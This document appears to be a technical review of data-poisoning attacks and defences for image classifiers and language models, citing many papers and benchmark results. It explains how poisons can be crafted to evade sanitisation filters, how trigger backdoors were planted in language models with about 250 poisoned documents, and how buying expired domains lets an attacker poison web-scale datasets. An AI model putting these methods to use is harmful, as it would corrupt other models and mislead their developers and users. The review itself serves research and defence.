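The papers that introduced these attacks tested them on different networks, datasets and pixel limits. Schwarzschild and colleagues recreated two of the attacks, feature collision and convex polytope, in settings close to the originals, then changed one condition at a time to see how much each result depended on it. Most of their success rates come from 100 trials, which gives a standard error of at most five percentage points. In each trial they picked the target, the attacker's chosen class and the base images at random, and attacked one of ten trained copies of the network. The original papers had used 30 and 50 trials per experiment, always on the same trained networks.

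### Changing one condition at a time

Feature collision started at a 92% success rate, using 50 watermarked poisons against a small AlexNet that the victim retrained in full. Convex polytope started at 88%, using five poisons among 500 images against a ResNet-18 in which the victim retrained only the last layer. The original papers reported much lower rates, about 60% and 50%. For convex polytope, a likely reason is that the attacker now designed the poisons on the victim's own network, whereas Zhu and colleagues had targeted networks unknown to the attacker. For feature collision, the victim trained on the poisons for 20 passes instead of ten.

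| Condition changed | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 88% |
| Network pretrained with augmentation and SGD | 51% | 19% or 12% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4% | 88% (no change) |
| Perturbation bound of 8 out of 255 | 7% | 80% |
| Network pretrained on a different dataset | 16% | 100% |
| Architecture unknown to the attacker | 4% | 16% |
| Target image mirrored | 7% | 40% |

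Augmentation matters because almost every developer uses it. Training on randomly cropped and mirrored images raised the ResNet-18's test accuracy from 87% to 95%, so an attack that works only without augmentation is limited to unusually poor classifiers. With augmentation, convex polytope succeeded 19% of the time according to the paper's main text and 12% according to an appendix. Schwarzschild and colleagues also concluded that networks trained with SGD, the standard optimiser for image networks, are harder to poison than those trained with Adam, which the original papers had used. Their results support this only for convex polytope, which succeeded 37% of the time with augmentation and Adam. Feature collision did slightly worse with Adam (42%) than with SGD (51%).

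Tightening the perturbation bound tests whether an attack still works when its poisons look clean. With a bound of 8 out of 255, feature collision almost stopped working, so its success against full retraining depended on changes that a person might notice. Convex polytope's success rate dropped by only eight points when its bound fell from about 26 to 8.

Few real attackers would know the victim's architecture, and both attacks did badly without that knowledge. Feature collision, though, may have done badly because the victim was a ResNet-18, not because the attacker didn't know the architecture. It also scored 4% in the separate test that simply made ResNet-18 the victim. The result for convex polytope is clearer, because its score fell from 88% to 16% when the victim changed from ResNet-18 to MobileNetV2, another modern network.

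In the original experiments, the victim had already trained on the same dataset before the poisons were added. Schwarzschild and colleagues instead pretrained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 different classes, and then trained it on CIFAR-10. Convex polytope became more successful. Feature collision succeeded 16% of the time, which is less than on AlexNet but more than the 4% on a ResNet-18 pretrained on CIFAR-10. The researchers suggested that this more realistic kind of transfer learning may be less vulnerable, but only the comparison with feature collision's AlexNet result supports that.

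Mirroring the target image imitates the way a physical object varies between photographs. Schwarzschild and colleagues consider it a mild change, so they expect real changes of angle or lighting to weaken the attacks more. However, these victim models were trained without mirrored images, so nothing in their training particularly encouraged them to classify an image and its reflection alike. With augmentation, a victim's error might carry over to the reflection more often. An attacker can also prepare for variation, as Aghakhani and colleagues did by targeting five photographs of the same car.

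The original papers mostly used a single pair of classes, but these pairs were not unusually easy to attack. Feature collision succeeded on them 80% of the time and convex polytope 83%, slightly less often than on random pairs.

### The common benchmark

Schwarzschild and colleagues then set up a benchmark in which every attack faces the same randomly chosen targets and base images, with a perturbation bound of 8 out of 255. It has two parts:

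- **Transfer learning.** The victim trains a new last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of them poisoned, using a frozen feature extractor pretrained on CIFAR-100. In the white-box test the attacker has that feature extractor. In the black-box test the attacker designs the poisons on a ResNet-18, and the victims use two other architectures, VGG11 and MobileNetV2.
- **Training from scratch.** The victim trains a whole network on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, 500 of them poisoned. The score is the average over all three architectures.

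Both budgets are 1% of the training set. The 25 poisons in the transfer test make up a tenth of one class, which Schwarzschild and colleagues considered generous to the attacker. When they searched Google Images for each of the ten class names, the largest single source supplied 5 to 14 of the first 100 results.

They also built a version on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and 100,000 training images, with 250 poisons in each test. These are the success rates for the attacks that don't use triggers:

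| Attack | CIFAR-10, white-box transfer | CIFAR-10, black-box transfer | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, white-box transfer | TinyImageNet, black-box transfer | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% | 49% | 2% | 4% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% | 14% | 1% | 0% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% | 100% | 10.5% | 44% |
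| Gradient matching | – | – | 26% | – | – | 32% |

An appendix gives lower CIFAR-10 transfer scores for two of the attacks, 16% and 3.5% for feature collision and 24% and 4.5% for convex polytope. With either set of scores, bullseye polytope is a serious threat when the attacker knows the victim's feature extractor, and none of the three feature-space attacks does well against an unknown extractor.

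Gradient matching's 26% is the average of its success rates on ResNet-18 (45%), MobileNetV2 (25%) and VGG11 (8%). The attacker had designed all the poisons on a ResNet-18. *Witches' Brew* reports that poisons designed on six networks at once, two of each architecture, averaged 41% on the same benchmark and reached 35% on VGG11. An attacker who can guess a few likely architectures can therefore avoid much of the drop from ResNet-18 to the other architectures.

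The biggest surprise on TinyImageNet was that bullseye polytope succeeded in 44% of trials against networks trained from scratch, compared with 2.3% on CIFAR-10. With only 25 trials, its lead over gradient matching (11 successes against 8) could easily be chance, but the difference from CIFAR-10 is too large for that. One possible reason for the higher rate is that the TinyImageNet victim network classified only about 59% of test images correctly, and a network may be easier to mislead on images it classifies with low confidence.

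### Some targets are much easier than others

An average over random targets can hide large differences between them. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured these differences for gradient matching in *Not All Samples Are Equal*. This paper is the first version of the study of easy and hard targets discussed in the last two sections, which they revised in September 2026. They tried to get each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images of planes misclassified as each of the nine other classes, using a 1% budget and eight newly trained ResNet-18 networks per attack.

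The 900 attacks succeeded 78.94% of the time on average, but 58.67% succeeded in all eight runs and 17.44% succeeded in at most three. If every attack had the same 79% chance in each run, only about 15% would succeed in all eight and about 1% in three or fewer. Most of the variation must therefore come from the target and the class the attacker wants.

Xu and colleagues looked for ways to predict a target's vulnerability without running an attack. Their main measure, ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA), is the share of correct predictions for an image throughout clean training. For CIFAR-10, they trained 100 networks for 40 passes each and recorded the prediction after every pass, giving 4,000 predictions per image. A high EPA means that networks learn the image early and their predictions rarely change afterwards.

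Among three car images, attacks succeeded 22% of the time against the one with an EPA of 99.9%, 90% against one with 68%, and 99% against one with 3%. Xu and colleagues then ran 72,000 attacks on the images with the highest and lowest EPA across all ten classes, and again found that low-EPA images were easier to poison. The difference was small for cats and dogs, which were easy to poison in general. In transfer learning, the bullseye polytope attack succeeded on 50% of high-EPA targets and 95% of low-EPA ones.

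These comparisons exaggerate the danger to images with low EPA. Clean networks usually misclassify an image with an EPA of 3%, so the attacker only has to change which wrong label it gets, and sometimes a clean network already gives it the label the attacker wants. Xu and colleagues excluded 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of target and class from a later analysis because at least one clean network gave the target the attacker's label at the end of training.

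EPA requires the image's correct label. A variant called DPS uses the share of predictions that went to the most frequent label, whether or not it is correct. The most frequent label was correct for 99.6% of the images in the top fifth of CIFAR-10 test images by DPS, compared with 80% of all test images.

Neither measure can show which wrong label is easiest to reach. For that, Xu and colleagues define the poisoning distance

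$$\delta = \min\{\eta > 0 : f(x_t;\, w_c - \eta g) = y_p\}.$$

Here $w_c$ are the parameters of a clean network $f$, $x_t$ is the target, $y_p$ is the attacker's label, and $g$ is the gradient of the loss on the target with that label. The formula measures how large a single step towards the wrong label must be to change the prediction. Someone who has only the trained network can compute it for all nine wrong labels in about 1.3 seconds. A fourth measure applies Lu and colleagues' lower bound on the budget to the parameters that this step reaches.

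Both measures usually varied with attack success as expected. For ships, the target class with the highest average success rate (93%) had an average distance of 0.085, compared with 0.119 for the class with the lowest (67%). But for horses the order was reversed, and the distances for individual images overlapped heavily in every class. The 2025 version also reported that EPA worked on TinyImageNet, based on eight targets. The revision found that EPA and DPS were much less predictive there, possibly because predictions are less stable during training when there are many similar classes. Someone protecting a few important images could use these measures to find the ones most at risk, but a score indicating low risk wouldn't prove that an image is safe.

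### Why one average is 79% and the other 26%

Much of the difference comes from the choice of victim networks. Xu and colleagues attacked only ResNet-18, and their attacker knew the architecture and the training method. The benchmark score is 45% against ResNet-18 and 26% across all three networks.

The remaining gap, between 79% and 45%, is probably due more to the perturbation bound and the length of training. *Witches' Brew* scored 90% on ResNet-18 when the bound was 16 and training lasted 40 passes, but 45% on the benchmark, where the bound is 8 and training lasts 200 passes. Xu and colleagues also trained for 40 passes but do not state their bound, so the effects of the two differences can't be separated. Using only planes as targets is unlikely to explain the higher rate, because planes were among the harder classes in their larger experiment.

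Gradient matching has no single success rate. The benchmark figure is better for comparing attacks, while the 79% is closer to what a well-informed attacker could achieve. Both could be badly wrong for a particular image.

### Does the percentage of poison matter, or the number?

Most papers give the budget as a percentage of the training set, but the percentage alone doesn't determine whether an attack succeeds. A 1% budget can mean 5 poisons in 500 images or 500 in 50,000. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the budget at 1% while increasing the size of the training set. In settings like the attacks' original ones, feature collision's success rate rose from 46% to 78%, while convex polytope's fell from 100% to 26%. In the benchmark's transfer setting, feature collision went up and down between 2% and 23%, and convex polytope peaked at 33% with 25 poisons before falling to 4% with 500.

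The number of poisons doesn't determine it either. In another experiment, Schwarzschild and colleagues added more poisons while keeping the training set at 2,500 images. Setting those results beside the ones at a constant 1% shows what happens when the number of poisons stays the same and the rest of the data grows. These are the white-box success rates for feature collision:

| Number of poisons | 2,500 training images | Poisons are 1% of the training set |
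|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23% | 10% (5,000 images) |
| 100 | 59% | 23% (10,000 images) |
| 250 | 93% | 14% (25,000 images) |

The attack succeeded less often every time clean data was added. Convex polytope shows the same pattern, with 250 poisons succeeding 49% of the time in the small training set and 2% in the large one. That comparison is a little extreme, since a whole class in the small set has only 250 images. But success also fell in the larger set with 50 and 100 poisons, where the attacker changes only part of a class. Success rates for these attacks are therefore hard to interpret without both the number of poisons and the size of the training set.

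Gradient matching may behave differently. On ImageNet it succeeded 80% of the time with a budget of 0.05%, or about 600 images, compared with the benchmark's 1%, or 500 images. The number of poisoned images may therefore matter more than the percentage, but other differences could also explain the result. ImageNet pictures are much larger, which gives the attacker more pixels to adjust, and the targets and training methods were different.

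The choice of target can also matter more than either measure of the budget. Xu and colleagues attacked the ten CIFAR-10 images with the highest EPA (the hard targets) and the ten with the lowest (the easy ones). Gradient matching succeeded on the hard targets 72.5% of the time with 2,500 poisons, or 5% of the training set. It did almost as well on the easy targets (70%) with 50 poisons. Raising the budget from 2% to 5% of the training set didn't improve the success rate on the hard targets.

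For indiscriminate attacks, the number of poisons needed has been proved to grow with the amount of clean data in one case. Lu and colleagues proved a minimum ratio of poisoned to clean examples for holding a model at chosen bad parameters. If the clean data doubles and its average gradient at those parameters stays the same, the minimum number of poisons doubles too.

### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

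The best evidence that the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their percentage of the training data comes from backdoors in language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models usually train on more text, so in the main comparison each model got about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The attacker wanted the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and to behave normally otherwise.

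The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The largest model's size could have made it easier to poison, which would hide the effect of the extra clean text. To check, Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of text, and the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned documents.

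Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. For example, they taught GPT-3.5-turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. Whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, the attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to exceed an 80% success rate. They fitted a formula to these results in which the number of poisoned examples needed grows roughly with $\log\log n$, where $n$ is the dataset size. According to the formula, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples requires only about five more poisoned examples. They warn that other formulas could fit the same data, so this one shouldn't be extended far beyond the sizes they tested.

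The number stays constant only if the training method does. For GPT-3.5-turbo, it rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers cut the learning rate to a sixteenth. Later training can also weaken the backdoor. After training on 50 to 100 examples of answering German questions in English, the model switched languages much less often, and similar training almost eliminated the backdoor in a smaller model.

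These results apply only partly to targeted attacks without a trigger, because adding clean data affects them differently from attacks with a trigger. In the earlier majority-vote example, the attacker must relabel about 50 examples in a sample of 2,000 but about 500 in a sample of 20,000, because the number of votes from clean examples grows with the sample. Neither sample has clean examples containing a rare trigger phrase, so adding more clean data doesn't teach the model how to respond to the trigger. An ordinary photograph of a plane resembles thousands of correctly labelled planes, and adding more of them may make the model more likely to classify it correctly.

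The language-model attacker also chooses what follows the trigger, which a clean-label attacker can't do. Control over the label seems to matter a great deal in image classification. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, the attacker added a white square to 5% to 20% of the training images and gave them a false label. Simple classifiers trained on these images gave that label to at least 97% of test images with the square. Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark includes two backdoor attacks that keep the correct labels and make only small changes to the training images. Neither succeeded more than 10% of the time, even though the attacker could add the trigger to the test image.

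## Experiments and proofs on defences

Most of these experiments attacked models that had no specific defence against poisoning, although ordinary data augmentation weakened some of the attacks. Most purpose-built defences look for poisons and remove them before training. They rely on different clues, such as a drop in accuracy, a position far from other data, or neighbours with a different label. Another approach keeps the poisons but limits how much each one can affect the model.

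### Rejecting examples that lower accuracy

RONI (Reject On Negative Impact) tests each new message before a spam filter learns from it. Nelson and colleagues drew 20 training messages and 50 validation messages from mail they already had. They trained SpamBayes on the 20 messages with and without the new one, and counted how many more validation messages the filter misclassified when the new one was included. They repeated this with five different samples and rejected the new message if it clearly increased errors on average. With only 20 training messages, the effect of adding one more is large enough to measure.

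Nelson and colleagues tested RONI on 120 ordinary spam messages and 105 messages from seven versions of the dictionary attack. Each attack message reduced the number of legitimate validation messages that SpamBayes classified correctly by an average of at least 6.8 out of about 25, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4 on average. A threshold between these values catches every attack message without rejecting any ordinary spam. The researchers called the experiment preliminary, and they chose the threshold using the same messages they tested it on. They also didn't test an attacker who adapts, for example by spreading the dictionary over many messages so that each does less harm.

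RONI misses the focused attack because that attack harms only one future email. Few of the old messages used for validation contain the attacker's chosen words, so the attack messages appear no more harmful than ordinary spam. The same problem arises with feature collision, which hardly lowers test accuracy. A defender could detect the harm by adding the target to the validation set, but would have to know the target in advance.

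Nelson and colleagues also tried leaving the attack messages in the training data and adjusting the filter's thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so a higher threshold might still separate them. With thresholds chosen on half of the training mail, the filter never marked legitimate mail as spam, but it marked almost all spam as "unsure", even when attack messages made up only 1% of the inbox.

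### Removing outliers

A poison often has to lie far from ordinary data to do much damage. In the one-number classifier from the first section, a poison at 20 moved the boundary from 2 to 3. If the victim discards every class-A point more than 3 away from the clean class average of 0, the most extreme poison that can remain is at 3 and moves the boundary only to 2.15.

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculated how much damage any attacker could do to a linear classifier protected by two filters. The sphere filter discards points that are too far from their class average in any direction. The slab filter measures distance only along the line joining the two class averages, the direction that matters most for telling the classes apart.

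Their bound uses the fact that the victim picks the classifier with the lowest training loss. That loss can't be higher than the loss of any other classifier $\theta$ on the same data. Against a fixed $\theta$, the most an attacker can do is put every poison at the point where $\theta$ has the highest loss, among the points that pass the filter. The victim's training loss, per clean example, is therefore at most

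$$\min_{\theta}\left[\tfrac{1}{n}L(\theta; D_{tr}) + \varepsilon \max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell(\theta; x, y)\right],$$

where $D_{tr}$ is the clean data, $n$ its size, $\varepsilon$ the number of poisons per clean example, $\ell$ the loss on one point and $F$ the set of points that pass the filter. Suppose some classifier has an average hinge loss of 0.03 on the clean data and a loss of at most 2 anywhere in $F$. With 3% poison, the victim's loss is at most 0.03 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.09. Every misclassified point has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the victim misclassifies at most 9% of the clean examples.

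This becomes a bound on test error if the classifier does about as well on test data as on the clean training data, and if the filter does not discard clean points that matter. The loss must also be convex, which rules out neural networks trained in full. Since the calculation requires the clean data, Steinhardt and colleagues recommend it for assessing a filter on known datasets, not for guaranteeing the performance of a deployed system.

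They first gave the filters the true class averages, which no real defender would know. They tested the filters on images of the digits 1 and 7 and on Koh and Liang's images of dogs and fish, adding poisoned examples equal to 30% of the clean data. No attack they tried raised the error above 4% on either dataset, and the upper bounds on the error were 7% for the digits and 10% for the dogs and fish. Their best attack also came close to the bound on training loss, so a cleverer attacker could have raised that loss only a little further.

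Film reviews from IMDB were much easier to attack. With 3% poison, the error in classifying reviews as positive or negative rose from 12% to 23%, even though the filters still used the true averages. The reviews have 89,527 word features, many of them irrelevant, which gives an attacker many ways to craft poison that passes the filters.

A real defender has to estimate the averages from data that may contain poisons. For the two image datasets, this made little difference up to 5% poison. At 30%, the attacker could shift the averages, which rotated the slab and let through poisons far outside the original limits. The error rose from about 1% to 40% for the digits and 22% for the dogs and fish.

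Like the noise limits, these bounds on average error don't guarantee that any particular image will be classified correctly. Feature collision flipped every target in the dog-and-fish task, but the victims used no filter, so the experiment doesn't show whether the sphere and slab filters would have removed the poisons.

### Poisons designed to pass the filters

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five filters, each of which discarded the most suspicious 5% of every class:

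- The sphere filter.
- The slab filter.
- A loss filter, which discards points that a model trained on all the data fits badly.
- A filter that finds the main directions in which the data vary and discards points lying far outside them.
- A neighbour filter, which discards points far from their fifth-nearest neighbour.

None of the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past these filters, so a defender who had tested only those attacks would have thought the filters worked. Koh and colleagues then designed poisons to evade the filters.

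Attackers can evade a filter that measures each point's distance to its five nearest neighbours by putting the poisons close together. In a tight cluster of six, each poison has five near neighbours, so the filter keeps them all, however far they are from the clean data. Clustering also makes a model more likely to fit the poisons, which lowers their loss. Koh and colleagues proved that clustering need not weaken an attack on a two-class support vector machine or logistic regression. If the filter allows a fixed convex region for each class, copies of two distinct points, one per class, can produce any model that a more scattered set of the same size could. An attacker can add a little noise to hide the duplicates.

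Clustering doesn't get poisons past the sphere and slab filters, because a few poisons hardly move a class average. To evade these filters, the attacker searches only among points that pass them. Two of the three attacks also begin by choosing a bad model for the victim to learn, as Mei and Zhu's attacker did, and then look for poisons that the bad model fits well. If the attack works, those poisons have low loss and pass the loss filter too.

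These are the highest errors the attacks reached with 3% poison, measured against whichever filter worked best:

| Dataset | Error on clean data | Error after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.7% | Little change |
| Dogs and fish | 1.3% | 8% |
| All ten digits | 7.5% | 13.7% |
| Enron spam | 2.9% | 23.7% |
| IMDB reviews | 11.9% | 29.2% |

The result for the digits 1 and 7 agrees with the 2017 bound. The results for the two text datasets show that the filters help little when the data are vulnerable to attack. Choosing the bad model first was also much faster. One such attack reached 17% error on Enron in 27 seconds, while an improved version of the 2012 gradient method took 286 minutes.

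The attacker in these tests knew the clean training data, the test set and the victim's training procedure. When the victim used a different loss function or made only one pass through the data, the attacks still beat four of the filters, but the loss filter greatly reduced the damage. The poisons could also carry false labels, which a person checking them might have noticed.

Koh and colleagues found that stronger regularisation made a victim using the sphere filter more vulnerable. A heavily regularised classifier can't fit both the clean data and the poisoned points, so it fits the clean data less well. By contrast, Demontis and colleagues had found that strong regularisation reduced the harm from the 2012 attack. Strong regularisation is therefore not a dependable defence.

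### Comparing labels with neighbours

Peri and colleagues designed Deep k-NN to defend against targeted clean-label attacks. The defence filters training images by comparing labels instead of distances. For each image, it finds the $k$ nearest training images in feature space and removes the image if its label differs from their most common label.

This catches feature collision because the attack has to put poisons close to the target, among images with a different label. If $k$ is too small, several poisons close together can form a majority of each other's neighbours. With 50 poisoned frogs around one airplane and $k = 60$, each poison could have 49 poisoned frogs and only 11 airplanes as neighbours, and would pass. Once $k$ is more than twice the number of poisons, the poisons can no longer form a majority. The defender doesn't know how many poisons there are, so Peri and colleagues recommend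 setting $k$ to between one and two times the number of images in a class. A much larger $k$ would include neighbours from other classes and remove too many clean images.

They tested the defence on 16 feature-collision attacks with 50 poisons each, and on 102 sets of five convex-polytope poisons. They counted only attacks that succeeded against an undefended victim:

| Defence | Feature-collision poisons removed | Clean images lost | Convex-polytope poisons removed | Clean images lost |
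|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep k-NN | 799 of 800 | 0.6% | 510 of 510 | 4.3% |
| Distance from class average in feature space | 395 of 800 | 1.0% | 509 of 510 | 9.1% |

Deep k-NN stopped every attack with little loss of accuracy. Adversarial training stopped 98.6% of the convex-polytope attacks without removing any images, but it lowered test accuracy from about 94% to 85%. Deep k-NN became less reliable when the target's class had fewer than about 70% as many images as the others, because the poisons then had too few correctly labelled neighbours. Copying images in the smaller class until all classes were the same size fixed this.

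Peri and colleagues acknowledge that the deep k-NN defence may fail if poisons don't cluster near the target. Neither MetaPoison nor gradient matching requires such clustering. The retest in *SAGE* confirmed this weakness for gradient matching, where deep k-NN found an average of only 19 to 56 of 500 poisons, depending on the perturbation bound.

The filter also did badly on attacks that work in feature space, finding 34 to 115 of 500 feature-collision poisons and about 65 to 219 of 500 bullseye-polytope poisons. These results may differ from the 2019 result partly because most of the feature-collision attacks in the retest failed even without a defence. A poison that never gets close to the target stays among images with its own label, so the filter is unlikely to remove it. That can't explain the result for bullseye polytope, which nearly always succeeded against undefended victims.

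### Using a few confirmed poisons

SAGE assumes that a forensic expert has already confirmed a few poisons as well as a few clean images. In the main tests on CIFAR-10, the defender had just 22 confirmed examples, with two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisons. A feature extractor trained on a different dataset, CIFAR-100, measures how similar every other training image is to these 22. The estimated probability that image $i$ is a poison is

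$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_{j} e^{\tau s_{ij}}\, g_j}{\sum_{j} e^{\tau s_{ij}}}.$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between the features of image $i$ and confirmed example $j$, and $g_j$ is 1 for a poison and 0 for a clean image. The constant $\tau$, learned along with the extractor, controls how much more weight the closest examples get. The defender removes the image if $\hat g_i$ is at least 0.5.

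Suppose $\tau$ is 13, and an image has a similarity of 0.8 to both poisons and 0.5 to all 20 clean images. Each poison then counts about 49 times as much as each clean image, so the estimate is 0.83 and the defender removes the image. The calculation does not require fitting a model, for which 22 examples would be too few.

The tests covered the three main clean-label attacks, with perturbation bounds of 8, 16 and 22 out of 255 and 20 trials for each combination. The ranges below cover the three bounds:

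| Attack | Success without a defence | Success with SAGE | Average poisons found, of 500 | Average images removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 15–35% | 0% | 490–497 | 769–995 |
| Bullseye polytope | 95–100% | 0% | 496–500 | 832–858 |
| Gradient matching | 75–100% | 0–5% | 480–496 | 827–897 |

Between a third and a half of the removed images were clean, but the total was never more than 2% of the training set. EPIC, a defence that drops examples whose gradients are unlike the others', cut the success rate of gradient matching to 5–10%, but removed 19,000 to 20,000 images.

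The number of poisons a filter finds is better evidence of how well it works than the drop in attack success. For gradient matching with a bound of 8, success fell from 75% to 10% after deep k-NN, even though about 481 of the 500 poisons were still in the data. Deep k-NN removed only about 205 of the 50,000 images, but test accuracy fell from 94.9% to 89.7%. Removing so few images should not lower accuracy by five percentage points, so the defended models were probably also trained differently from the undefended ones. The accuracy loss with SAGE was almost the same, so the filtering may not explain all of the drop in gradient matching's success.

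On TinyImageNet, SAGE found 126 of 250 bullseye-polytope poisons, and attack success fell from 30% to 10%. This drop, from six successes to two in 20 trials, could be chance. SAGE was weaker against backdoors, which still succeeded 13% to 46% of the time.

The defence depends on someone finding the first poisons, and professional annotators missed most of the poisons in Zeng and colleagues' test. It also assumes that the remaining poisons resemble the confirmed ones. An attacker could make the poisons more varied, or add a term to the attack's objective that keeps them away from likely reference examples. *SAGE* proposes testing both changes but doesn't do so. Outlier filters give reason for caution, since they too had stopped every attack that wasn't designed to evade them.

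### Training many models and letting them vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed a defence that doesn't have to identify any poisons. It works in three steps:

1. A hash function, which turns each example into a number, assigns every training example to one of $k$ parts.
2. The defender trains a separate model on each part.
3. To classify a new input, all $k$ models vote, and the most popular label wins.

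Which part an example goes into depends only on the example itself. For images, Levine and Feizi used the sum of the pixel values. Inserting a new example therefore can't move any existing example to another part, and it can affect only one model. In the worst case, that model switches its vote from the leading label to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two votes.

Suppose 1,000 models cast 560 votes for "airplane", 420 for "frog" and 20 for other labels. The gap is 140, so 70 insertions could at most produce a tie at 490 votes each. With fewer than 70, the answer has to stay "airplane", whatever the attacker inserts and however much they know. In general, if the top two labels have $n_1$ and $n_2$ votes, the prediction is safe against

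$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1-n_2}{2} \right\rfloor$$

insertions or deletions, or one fewer if the defender's tie-breaking rule favours the runner-up.

Altering an existing example can do twice as much harm as inserting a new one. The altered version may have a different hash, so one part of the training data loses the original and another gains the new version. The models trained on those two parts can then both change their votes, so about 35 alterations might be enough to change the prediction in the example.

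The guarantee requires training to give exactly the same model every time it runs on the same data. Otherwise a model might change its vote even though its own data hadn't changed. Levine and Feizi therefore sorted the examples in each part and fixed the random seed. They reported how many insertions or deletions the vote could withstand while still guaranteeing a correct answer on half of the test images:

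| Dataset | Parts | Training images per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST digits | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None for half the images |

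On MNIST, a vote among models trained on only 20 images each can withstand many poisons. On CIFAR-10, splitting the training set into more parts makes each model so inaccurate that the vote is closer and the guarantee weaker. The best setting classifies only 70% of clean images correctly, while a ResNet-18 trained on the whole dataset gets about 95%. Levine and Feizi used a different network, so some of that gap may come from the architecture.

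Nine changes are 0.018% of the CIFAR-10 training set. The benchmark attacks alter 500 images, which counts as up to 1,000 changes, and the 2018 attack on full retraining used 50 poisons. The CIFAR-10 guarantee covers none of these attacks, though it would cover one that inserts a single poison. An attack outside the guaranteed budget may still fail, because the proof assumes that every poison completely controls one model's vote. The guarantee also holds for each test image separately, so, unlike the 2017 bound, it covers targeted attacks.

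Another certified defence, by Weber and colleagues, gives a guarantee that holds as long as the total size of the changes to the training images stays below a limit. An attacker may alter every image, but only by a tiny amount. According to Levine and Feizi, the largest guarantee reported for a pair of MNIST digits covered a total distortion of two pixels across all 13,007 training images.

### Stronger guarantees

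Much of the accuracy lost by voting comes from training each model on so little data. Levine and Feizi avoided this problem for attackers who can change only labels. The images are then trustworthy, so every model can use features learned from all of them and needs only the labels in its own part. With 1,000 parts on CIFAR-10, the vote was 89.0% accurate, and its predictions on half the test images withstood 392 label changes. A feature extractor trained on trusted outside data might help in a similar way against inserted images, because they couldn't affect it.

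Later work also looked for better ways to combine the models. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) trains the models on overlapping parts of the data. Run-off Election, which *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) cites, adds a second vote between the two leading labels. If the lethal dose conjecture of Wang and colleagues is true, such changes can improve the guarantee by at most a constant factor when the individual models already learn from as few examples as possible. Large improvements would then have to come from models that need less data.

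*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) improves the guarantee by dropping the assumption that one poisoned example controls a whole model. Its method, EnsembleCert, accounts for how many label changes each model can withstand. In the case with 560 and 420 votes, if every model needed three changed labels before it switched its vote, and changing a label didn't move a training example to another part, an attacker would need about 210 changes instead of 70.

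With models that are robust in this sense, a few large parts gave stronger guarantees than many small ones. Using fewer, larger parts could reduce the loss of accuracy. The calculation is exact only for sufficiently wide neural networks, and it covers changed labels but not inserted or altered images.

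## Evidence from real datasets, incidents and practitioners

Most of the experiments so far start with the poisons already in the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an attacker could get them there. They knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset.

### Buying part of a dataset

Many of the largest image datasets are lists of web addresses, each with a caption or label, and users download the pictures themselves. This saves storage and avoids some privacy and copyright problems, but anyone who buys an expired domain in the list can change the pictures that users download from it.

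Someone who buys an image's web address can change the picture but not its caption. This restricts the attacker less than the clean-label rule does, because nobody compares the new picture with the caption. If the caption is "dog", the attacker can use any picture, including the target itself, and doesn't need to disguise the poisons as feature collision does.

Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets to find out how much of the data was for sale. They ran the lookups from two data centres, in May and again in August 2022. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed, and as buyable if a registrar was also offering it. They calculated that an attacker who started with the domains hosting the most images per dollar could have bought 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of captioned images, for $60 a year at July 2023 prices. That is about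 41,000 images in LAION-400M and 75,000 in COYO-700M.

Older datasets tend to be more exposed. Expired domains hosted about 6.5% of the images in PubFig, a face dataset from 2010, but only 0.7% of those in LAION-400M, from 2021. New datasets can also be vulnerable. On the day COYO-700M came out, $1,000 would have bought expired domains hosting 0.1% of its images. Collecting the image addresses had taken nearly a year, and some domains had expired in the meantime.

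This attack only affects people who download the dataset after the attacker buys the domains. To check whether people were still downloading the datasets, the researchers bought six domains from each one and logged the requests. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the URLs they controlled across all six domains, which excluded most ordinary web crawlers. Over six months they recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. Carlini said in a workshop talk, *Practical poisoning of machine learning models*, that they controlled 0.01% of each dataset.

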